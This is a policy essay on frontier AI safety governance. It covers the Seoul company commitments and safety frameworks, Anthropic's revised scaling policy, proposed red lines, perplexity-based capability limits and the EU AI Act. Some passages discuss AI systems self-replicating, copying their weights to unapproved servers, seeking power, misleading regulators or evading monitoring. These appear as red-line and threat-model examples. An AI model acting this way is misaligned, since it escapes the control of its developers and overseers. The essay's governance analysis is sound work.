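OpenAI's framework, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), shows how thresholds work. METR is a non-profit that tests AI models and helped develop the idea of such frameworks. OpenAI classes a model as "High" in biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help a novice with basic training create a known threat. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, OpenAI classes it as "Critical" and requires safeguards during development too.

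The deadline for publishing a framework was the Paris summit, less than nine months later.

### Why other subjects mostly stayed out

Governments have less room to add subjects to developers' promises about their own models than to a summit declaration. A developer can delay a dangerous model, but a government has little reason to ask it to reform a school system or build a national power grid, because it cannot do either. France and India could neglect the Seoul commitments when they hosted later summits, but they could not rewrite them, because companies, not governments, had signed them.

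In the text before the eight commitments, the companies also made broader promises to help users recognise AI-generated content, prioritise research on risks to society and help address "the world's greatest challenges". These promises do not have to appear in a safety framework, which must focus on "severe risks".

However, the signatories did not define "severe", and some companies interpreted it broadly. METR found that Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. Nvidia's framework lists large-scale discrimination alongside cyberattacks and weapons. These harms are real, but a framework that treats insecure code as a severe risk may barely cover pandemics. As with the International AI Safety Report, the remedy is to define severity in the text.

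### Twelve frameworks from twenty companies

Four more companies, 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia, joined before the Paris summit, bringing the total to 20. The UK government added them to its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) three days before the summit opened.

By December 2025, METR counted 12 published frameworks, covering 60% of the signatories. Ten came from the original 16 companies and two, Magic's and Nvidia's, from the four that signed later. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had published nothing. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was about AI that runs on its devices. Mistral, the leading French developer, had missed the deadline set for the Paris summit.

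Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that none of the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu) had published a framework. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies also made a domestic pledge to assess their models before release and keep testing them afterwards. But Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by the consultancy Concordia AI in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations.

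The timing suggests the deadline mattered. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, already counted 12 companies with frameworks in May 2025, three months after the Paris summit. The total was still 12 in December and in March 2026. Companies that meant to publish did so around the deadline, and the others had no later deadline to meet.

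Publishing a framework is also a weak measure of safety. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) examined how far leading developers had carried out their frameworks. The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, classed two frameworks as substantially implemented, based on the companies' own statements, and a third as in progress. It could not tell how far two others had been implemented.

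xAI published the framework it promised in Seoul, but by July 2026 it was getting a failing grade. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked it seventh, down from fourth. Reviewers ranked Anthropic first, and also failed DeepSeek and last-placed Mistral.

### What the frameworks contain

The most detailed assessment of the frameworks comes from the research group SaferAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

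They also calculated that a company that adopted the best practice among the 12 for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Best practices combined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

The 54% is more damaging to the companies than the 18%, because it is harder to call a practice unrealistic when a competitor has already adopted it. A developer can object to the 18% on the grounds that aviation has had decades to refine its methods, or that SaferAI helped to write the standard it used for the scoring. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could improve without new science. Any company could appoint a senior executive responsible for risk, but the median score on that criterion was zero. Seven of the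 12 also scored zero for involving internal auditors.

The frameworks are weakest where catastrophic risk is hardest to manage. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. For loss of control, most described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they would use. Stelling and colleagues assessed only what companies had written, so the scores don't show whether a company follows its framework or acts responsibly.

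METR's comparison of 12 frameworks shows that few companies wrote down the central promise made in Seoul. Nine frameworks included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development. Only six companies, 30% of the signatories, had both: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic has since changed its policy.

### No inspector and no penalty

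The signatories did not name anyone to check whether they had met their commitments. The Paris closing statement did not record who had met the deadline, although the organisers had planned a review.

Outside groups checked compliance instead. Eight days after the summit, the watchdog The Midas Project reported that most of the original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had failed to meet every part of the commitments, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Such groups can embarrass a company but cannot compel it to share its test results.

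The White House made the same mistake a year before Seoul, when it obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies on these commitments, using public evidence for 30 yes-or-no indicators. The companies averaged 53%, with OpenAI at 83% and Apple at 13%. The average for securing model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

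These scores probably understate what the companies did, because most of the pledges did not require them to publish anything, and companies have good reasons to keep their security arrangements private. But outsiders cannot tell whether a company that publishes nothing has kept its pledges. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a pledge on what they did about each part of it.

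The Seoul signatories also reserved the right to change their approaches to all eight commitments, which "may evolve in the future", provided they explained the changes publicly. Some flexibility is sensible, since a test that was hard for the models of 2024 may be trivial for those of 2026. But the clause covers the promise not to deploy as well as the choice of test, so a company could abandon that promise and still comply with the text.

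A company that breaks its commitments faces no fine and stays on the list. The only penalty is damage to its reputation, which is probably greatest for companies that publish detailed promises, because critics can compare their conduct with what they promised.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and several competitors modelled theirs on it. The policy required a set of safeguards for each level of dangerous capability. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. On 24 February 2026, the company introduced a new version without that promise.

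Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the main reason. If one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

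Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describe another reason. Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to make that finding. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argued that no one could yet meet the most demanding security standards.

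The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. Security strong enough to stop hackers working for a state has become a recommendation for the industry. The company also added two new kinds of document:

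- A Risk Report, every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from Anthropic's models and explains why the company is going ahead with them.
- A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals for security and other safety work, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments".

Anthropic would still delay a highly capable model in two situations. To count as highly capable, a model must be able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good.

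These conditions don't cover the most likely case. Suppose three companies are within two months of each other, and two have excellent safeguards while the third has almost none. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and its competitors are not all safe. A single careless company therefore releases Anthropic from its duty to wait when the danger is greatest.

According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word, and some decided that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. Zhang and colleagues quote METR's policy director, who feared a "frog-boiling effect" in which the danger rises gradually without any single step setting off an alarm.

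Williams and Freund were also critical at first but became more positive. They point out that the old promise was never absolute, because in a footnote to the 2024 version Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections. They already doubted that the company would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that nobody will keep. They also value the Risk Reports, which cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

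Williams and Freund's strongest criticism is that a Risk Report that describes an unacceptable risk and then justifies going ahead will get much less attention than a pause would have. If a leading developer stopped work because its own model was too dangerous, governments would find that hard to ignore. Williams and Freund also thought Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys the most capable models.

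Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic board member defended the change as a way to avoid "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to change course when he heard the Sirens. A commitment to pause is useful for the same reason, since the pressure to continue will be greatest when a competitor is close behind.

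Anthropic's argument about competition is still serious, and the Seoul commitments could have helped to answer it. Sixteen companies made the same promise on the same day, and a shared promise can let competitors leave a race that none of them can leave alone. But it only works if each company can see that the others are keeping the promise. Nobody collected evidence of this, so by 2026 Anthropic had little reason to rely on its competitors.

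The change could also spread. Stelling and colleagues had already found that several companies measure acceptable risk by comparison with their competitors, so when one company lowers its standard, these companies can lower theirs without editing their policies. By 8 July, Anthropic had revised its policy four more times. An evaluator therefore needs to keep and compare every version, since the latest may not show what the company has removed.

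### The Delhi commitments

Five days before the new policy took effect, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined other company heads on stage in Delhi to support the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. These are also voluntary and addressed to developers, but they do not deal with catastrophic risk.

*What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?* (Kumar, 2026) describes the two parts of the New Delhi commitments. The companies will publish anonymised statistics on how people use AI, so that governments can see its effects on jobs and skills. They will also work together on testing models in different languages and cultural settings. In Digital Watch's transcript, *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw promised two commitments and then listed four, the last three all about multilingual testing. He did not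 mention severe risks, thresholds or the Seoul commitments.

The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) names 11 of the companies involved. Seven had also signed in Seoul: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other four, BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket, are Indian.

The new promises formally supplement the old ones, a pattern Mahoney and Thelen call layering. Nobody withdrew the Seoul commitments, and a company can both count its Hindi-language users and test for biological weapons risks.

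In practice, the Delhi promises took the place that safety frameworks had held at earlier summits. The companies are due to publish their usage statistics by the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, and The Asia Group expects them to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima framework. The eight companies that had not produced the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul got no new deadline. A host who wanted to protect the earlier work could have asked for both the usage statistics and the overdue frameworks in the same announcement.

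The pledge does not require the companies to test whether safeguards against dangerous requests work in every language. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, welcome it as a first step but fear it could become a box-checking exercise. They want independent evaluators and published results. Both would have improved the Seoul commitments too.

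### Third-party compliance reviews

Companies could supply some of the missing evidence by paying an independent reviewer to check whether they follow their own frameworks. Homewood and colleagues call this a compliance review and distinguish it from an adequacy review, in which the reviewer judges whether the framework is good enough. If a company promises to test its models once a year, a compliance reviewer would check whether the tests took place, but not whether once a year is often enough.

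Homewood and colleagues describe several levels of ambition for a review. At the least ambitious level, one of the big accounting firms reads policies and organisation charts, and the company announces only that a review took place. At the most ambitious, accountants and technical experts interview staff and examine internal systems every 12 months. The company then publishes a summary and delays certain actions, such as a release, until it complies in key areas. The least ambitious version would be almost useless as a safeguard, because a company could fail the review without anyone outside knowing.

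Developers have some reason to hesitate about outside reviews. A reviewer who sees a company's security arrangements could leak them, and one study that Homewood and colleagues cite found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. Reviews also take up managers' time, and a careless one could give false reassurance. Banks and nuclear operators face similar problems but still use outside reviewers, restricting their access and logging every file they open.

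Anthropic and G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, had both promised compliance reviews by 2025. Anthropic's new policy keeps this promise, with a review about once a year, but limits the reviews to procedure. A reviewer can check whether a Risk Report came out on time but not whether its conclusions were right. Anthropic requires outside experts to assess the substance only if a model is highly capable and the company has removed important information from the public report, and it decides for itself whether both conditions apply.

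Reviews would be more useful if every signatory had to commission them. Homewood and colleagues note that reviews could show competitors that a company really is taking precautions, which is the kind of evidence Anthropic says it needs before it will promise to wait. With little effort, a summit host could ask each signatory to publish a reviewer's summary every year and list the companies that did not.

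### Why the pledges still mattered

The best argument for the Seoul commitments is that they gave lawmakers something to copy. Well before he rewrote Anthropic's policy, Karnofsky had argued that voluntary frameworks could serve as prototypes for regulation. California, New York and the EU have since drawn on them in their rules for frontier developers, as Williams and Freund point out. A legislator who wants to require safety frameworks can answer the objection that they are impractical by pointing to 12 companies that have already written one.

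The Seoul commitments deserve only part of the credit, since lawmakers could have copied the three frameworks that existed before the summit. But nine more companies published frameworks afterwards, and a practice is easier to present as an industry standard when 12 companies on three continents follow it than when only three companies do.

Turning pledges into law also gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible in their frameworks, if a regulator can fine them for breaking those promises. Anthropic now meets its legal duties through a separate compliance document, which leaves it free to change its main policy without breaking the law. Lawmakers therefore need to set some minimum content for the frameworks themselves.

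The organisers of a future pledge should plan for this. The White House commitments were meant to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force, according to the companies that made them. The Seoul signatories could have gone further and accepted a date, such as two years after the summit, by which governments would either write the promises into law or explain publicly why they had not. Companies would then have had a reason to make their promises workable, and a change of host would not have ended the discussion.

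## Fixed red lines

The companies that made the Seoul commitments can revise their promises and still comply with the text. Campaigners for red lines want outright prohibitions that companies cannot revise, such as a ban on letting a model decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

A red line applies whatever precautions a developer takes, whereas a threshold lets the developer carry on once it has taken them. The Seoul text describes a threshold, because it calls a severe risk intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". Even campaigners sometimes confuse the two. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that began in September 2025, cites OpenAI's promise to halt work on a model with critical hacking abilities as a red line in practice. But that promise is a threshold, because OpenAI would resume the work once it had specified strong enough safeguards.

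### Why a short prohibition is hard to bargain away

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how people can arrive at the same answer without discussing it. He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they could not communicate beforehand. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Other places would have worked as well, but each person expected the other to think of Grand Central. Economists call such an answer a focal point.

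Schelling thought limits in war work in a similar way. The powers fighting in Europe in the Second World War did not use poison gas on the battlefield. Enemies could recognise "no gas" as a limit without negotiating, but "some gas" would have required them to agree on how much, where and against whom, and they had no way to do that.

When drafting a summit text, a host can cut a page on risk to a paragraph and then to a sentence, and call each version a compromise. A red line such as "no AI system may launch a nuclear weapon" can't be cut down in stages like this. Delegates have to keep it or delete it, and journalists will probably notice if they delete it. But this protects only a red line that is already in the text, and doesn't stop a host from leaving it out from the start.

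*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website, separates limits on how people use AI from limits on how AI systems behave. A government can ban a use, such as mass surveillance of public spaces, and punish whoever breaks the ban, even though the software is still capable of it. A limit on behaviour applies to the system's design. For example, the developer has to build a model that refuses to help with a biological weapon even if a user orders or tricks it, and has to prove this before release, because no fine can reverse a lasting loss of control. Red lines that covered only uses would leave out most of the danger of losing control, since a model can escape control without any user wanting it to.

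### The main lists

Scientists drew up an influential short list in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that brings together Chinese and Western experts. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, 24 people signed it, including Bengio and two other Turing Award winners, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five lines:

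- A system must not be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help.
- It must not act to gain undue power or influence.
- It must not substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction or break the biological and chemical weapons conventions.
- It must not be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
- It must not be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines.

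All five red lines concern catastrophic risk. The signatories called the list non-exhaustive and planned to build on it at later meetings.

That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement shows that the two leading AI powers can agree on a single prohibition when neither loses anything by it. However, it is not a treaty, provides for no inspections, and does not rule out AI in the systems that warn of an attack. A president with a few minutes to respond to a warning from an AI system would have only formal control of the decision. The Global Call's version goes further and would also keep AI out of critical command-and-control decisions.

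The Global Call began on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, with more than 200 prominent supporters and 50 organisations. It now lists over 300 people and 90 organisations. The individual signatories include 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, 11 former heads of state and ministers, and some senior staff of AI developers, such as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Z.ai, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, signed as a company, though it had missed the Seoul deadline for a safety framework. Signing requires very little of a developer because the call is addressed to governments.

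The signatories urge governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement, but they don't specify the lines. The campaign gives ten examples, six about how AI is used and four about how it behaves, and leaves the choice to scientists and diplomats. Not specifying the lines made the call easier to sign, but it left the deadline as the only fixed part of the demand.

In July 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Global Dialogue in Geneva that his four priorities were safety, red lines, capacity and transparency, according to IISD, a research institute. The examples of red lines in UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* are children's safety and human rights in policing, healthcare, justice and social services. These suggest a much broader idea of red lines than the one in Beijing.

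### The end-of-2026 deadline

The deadline will almost certainly pass without the agreement the campaign wanted. Its organisers had hoped that governments would endorse initial red lines in Delhi in February, and that the Geneva Dialogue would define a fuller set in July. Neither the Delhi declaration nor the Geneva Co-Chairs' points of convergence included any red lines. The organisers also suggested that the UN's scientific panel write a brief on red lines, but the panel chose other subjects.

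Even if the plan had gone well, governments would have begun to negotiate only at about the time the call wanted enforcement to be in place. The plan's last step was a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or a statement by willing ministers launching them.

Before the Geneva meeting, the campaign reported that it had been in contact with diplomats from more than 20 countries and held six workshops in six months. But it overstates the progress made since its launch. It counts Pope Francis among the leaders who have backed binding international guardrails, but he died five months before the launch. It also counts Vice President Vance, even though he told the Paris summit that growth should come before safety.

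On 29 September, six AI companies signed a safety accord with President Trump at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves". The accord is a national pledge about how companies manage risk, and it does little to meet demands for international prohibitions.

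### Adding lines to the list

Red lines can lose their force as summit agendas can, because supporters of other causes want their own concerns on the list. The table compares the Beijing statement and the Global Call's examples with The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026). That report covers a meeting of 76 experts from 16 countries, held in London despite the "Athens" in the report's title, and notes that they did not reach full consensus.

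| List | Catastrophic risk | Other subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beijing statement | Self-replication or improvement, power-seeking, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, deception | None |
| Global Call examples | Nuclear command, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, self-replication, systems that people cannot shut down | Autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, impersonation, children's safety, mass persuasion |
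| Athens 2025 report | Loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, AI control of critical infrastructure | Autonomous weapons and military escalation, manipulation and children's safety, human rights and justice |

All five lines in the first list concern catastrophic risk, as do five of ten in the second and four of seven in the third. Autonomous weapons could arguably be counted either way. The number of catastrophic lines has hardly changed, so this is layering, but negotiators now have to divide their attention between these lines and others.

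On 8 July, the day after the Global Dialogue ended, the UN human rights office and two coalitions of digital rights groups ran a session on red lines at a 180-person meeting in Geneva. Participants wanted a broader list, with prohibitions or moratoriums on any use of AI fundamentally incompatible with human rights, including economic and social rights. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) summarises their reasons. They argued that international human rights law already requires governments to draw red lines, and that lawyers and affected communities have spent decades working out what counts as unacceptable harm. People are already suffering some of these harms, they said, so policymakers should act on the existing evidence instead of waiting for scientists to agree.

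Red lines against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance also have a good claim to wide support, since all 193 members of UNESCO have adopted a recommendation against both uses. No list of catastrophic red lines has comparable backing.

People who want a short list reply that catastrophes are different because nobody can compensate the victims or try again. They also worry that a longer list is harder to negotiate. If each line independently had a 90% chance of being acceptable to every government whose signature matters, a list of five would have a 59% chance of success and a list of ten only 35%. A government that would have accepted a ban on self-replicating AI could easily refuse to sign if the list also banned mass surveillance.

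Some of the Geneva proposals would also be hard to express as lines. Participants argued that cumulative effects, such as those from building very large data centres, can make a use of AI inherently objectionable. That may be true, but no single data centre would be the one that crosses the line. Governments would do better to regulate such harms by degree, with limits on water or electricity use.

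Separate texts would suit human-rights and catastrophic-risk red lines better than one long list. Most human-rights lines limit how people use AI, and legislatures can ban such uses and courts can punish them, as the EU has begun to do with its prohibited practices. Most catastrophic-risk lines limit how AI systems behave, and enforcing them takes specialists with access to unreleased models. If the texts were separate, many governments might sign only the one on human rights. This drawback would matter less than it seems, because the agreement on catastrophic risk needs the countries with frontier developers first.

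### What would count as self-replication

A short line still needs a definition. The article on the OECD's site recommends starting with one case that is clearly acceptable and another that is clearly not, then using examples to narrow the grey area between them. It treats self-replication as easier to define than power-seeking, because copying is an identifiable action, whereas a model that asks for more computing power may only be trying to finish its task. Even so, some cases are difficult:

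- An engineer tells an agent to start 50 copies of itself to answer customers. This is acceptable, because a person ordered it.
- An agent copies its weights to a rented server without permission and keeps running there. This is a breach.
- An agent with a large task starts ten helpers through its developer's normal service. The engineer approved the task but did not know about the helpers.
- An agent rewrites the code that will train its successor, under a general permission to improve the company's software.

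The Beijing red line is hardest to apply where it covers a system that, without human approval, improves itself or creates another of similar or greater ability. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The line would forbid very little at such a company if a general permission counted as approval, but it would stop much of the work if people had to approve every change.

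The Beijing scientists required both human approval and human assistance, while the Global Call's example requires only authorisation. A system that designed its successor alone and then got a manager's approval would cross the Beijing line but not the other. Separate lines for copying and self-improvement would be clearer. The first could forbid a system to run copies of itself, or of a similar model, on any machine that a named person has not approved for the purpose. Governments could then negotiate the line on self-improvement separately, so that failure to agree on it would not delay the simpler one on copying.

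IDAIS wants the burden of proof to fall on developers, who would meet it through experiments, numerical guarantees or mathematical proofs. Its later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* specifies that developers should make their case to national authorities. A testing institute could check that case, and the British one already has tests for the steps involved in replication.

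But the OECD article concedes that the developers of today's language models probably cannot prove that a system will stay within a red line. Suppose a model makes no unauthorised copy in 1,000 independent trials. The tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3%, which at a million runs a day would allow up to 3,000 copies a day. The real risk is higher because the trials sample ordinary behaviour, while hostile users search for inputs that make the model cross the line.

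Taken literally, the burden of proof could keep every current frontier model off the market. The article accepts this and compares AI to nuclear power, where an operator must show that an accident is extremely unlikely before starting the reactor, whether or not anyone knows how to build one that safe. This position is consistent, but it turns a modest-sounding rule into something close to a pause, which a government willing to sign the rule might refuse. Negotiators should settle the standard of proof before they treat the red line as agreed.

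IDAIS proposes responding to breaches by denying countries access to global markets unless an international audit finds that their rules meet a common standard. The Global Call suggests national licences, severe penalties and an inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. These measures might deter a careless company, but they would not help much once a model had copied itself. An agreement also needs emergency duties, such as shutting down the original model, telling other governments within 24 hours and asking cloud companies to search for copies.

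Somebody also has to declare that a red line has been breached, because a breach is much less visible when nobody has that job. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies. Whether they had crossed the Beijing line on cyberattacks depended on how serious the harm was, and no institution had the authority to decide.

### A limit measured by perplexity

Pachocki, the OpenAI scientist who signed the Global Call, proposed limits that are easier to measure in November 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reported that the limits could be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text.

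Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and lower scores are better, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity below which no developer could go. Developers first train a model to predict text in pieces called tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words. This stage is called pretraining. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 25% has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. At 50%, its perplexity falls to 2.

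On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, built this idea into a broader proposal. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called for limits on how much more capable than people superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, can become. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

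In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This goes too far, because a limit that moves only after a successful safety case still binds a developer until then. But the limit would work as a series of thresholds, and if each company judged its own safeguards, there would be no limits in practice.

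Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that has continued to track progress while many other tests have become too easy, as Lorica (2026) acknowledges in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. OpenAI also published its own scores, which gave competitors useful information. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR staff member who thought perplexity was a much better basis for limits than computing power, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips.

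Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, describes the drawbacks.

Loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as coding and gets feedback on the results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on an overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

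Kaplan also thought that companies could cheat very easily, by changing their training so that the loss looked worse without making the model less capable. Limiting only pretraining would also push them to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

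Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, but OpenAI's record supports his main objection. Mowshowitz notes that the company's pretraining scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would have allowed most of OpenAI's progress until late 2025. Pretraining has improved quickly since then, so the same kind of limit might be more restrictive now.

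Scores from different companies are not comparable either. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each developer measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Suppose two equally good models read the same passage, each with a total loss of 2,600. One splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,000. Their average losses per token are 2.0 and 2.6, which give perplexities of 7.4 and 13.5. An inspector could make scores comparable by testing every model on the same secret text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters. This would not solve the problem that o3 exposed.

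Kaplan would add three measures: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last two resemble the Beijing lines on deception and self-improvement. They are also harder to measure, and a company may be tempted to choose tests that suit it.

Developers can measure perplexity precisely, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular model is dangerous. Testers cannot rule out self-replication, which is plainly dangerous. Governments could use perplexity to decide when an outside body must test a model, and prohibit self-replication itself. For example, a set fall in loss or a five-point rise in overall capability could trigger an independent replication test before the developer continues. If a company disguised its loss, regulators might still detect this from the capability score.

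## Writing a separate safety track into law

Unlike company pledges and proposed red lines, a statute can be enforced against a developer. The European Union, California and New York have each passed one that gives frontier developers legal duties separate from the rules for other AI.

### The EU's tier for the most advanced models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 mostly regulates AI by its use. A system that screens job applicants, for example, is "high-risk", so its maker must meet rules on data, record-keeping and human oversight. Chapter V covers general-purpose models whatever people use them for, and it puts the heaviest duties on models with "systemic risk". Such risks come from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely enough to harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

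A model belongs in this tier if it has "high-impact capabilities". These are hard to judge in advance, so the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) has them. The European Commission can also add a model below this threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the tier is for the most advanced models of the day, so its membership may change over time.

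The next four articles set out what providers must do.

- Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that a model will meet it.
- Article 53 requires all providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Some open-source models are exempt from part of this.
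- Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.
- Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk. Their providers must test them, including with deliberate attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

### The Safety and Security chapter

Article 55 is short, so the Commission asked independent experts to draft a code of practice that explains how to comply with it. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, with separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk, so a small company with a modest language model can ignore it. Because the chapters were separate, negotiators could also argue about copyright without reopening the provisions on weapons.

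The chapter has ten commitments. A company first writes a Safety and Security Framework explaining how it will keep the systemic risks from its models acceptable, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. It then identifies and analyses the risks of a particular model and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the company must add safeguards and repeat the process until every risk is acceptable, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Two further commitments cover the safeguards, one for the model's behaviour and one for security against theft.

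The last four commitments commit the company to sending a report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, assigning responsibility for risk to named levels of management, reporting serious incidents, and keeping records. According to the law firm BCLP, a first incident report is due within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

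Much of this resembles what 16 companies promised in Seoul. The main difference is that a regulator can ask for the documents. But companies still write their own criteria for acceptable risk, so the chapter's value depends on whether the AI Office is willing to reject weak ones.

Every company that follows the chapter must assess four specified risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse covers models that make it much easier to carry out an attack, or make the attack much worse.
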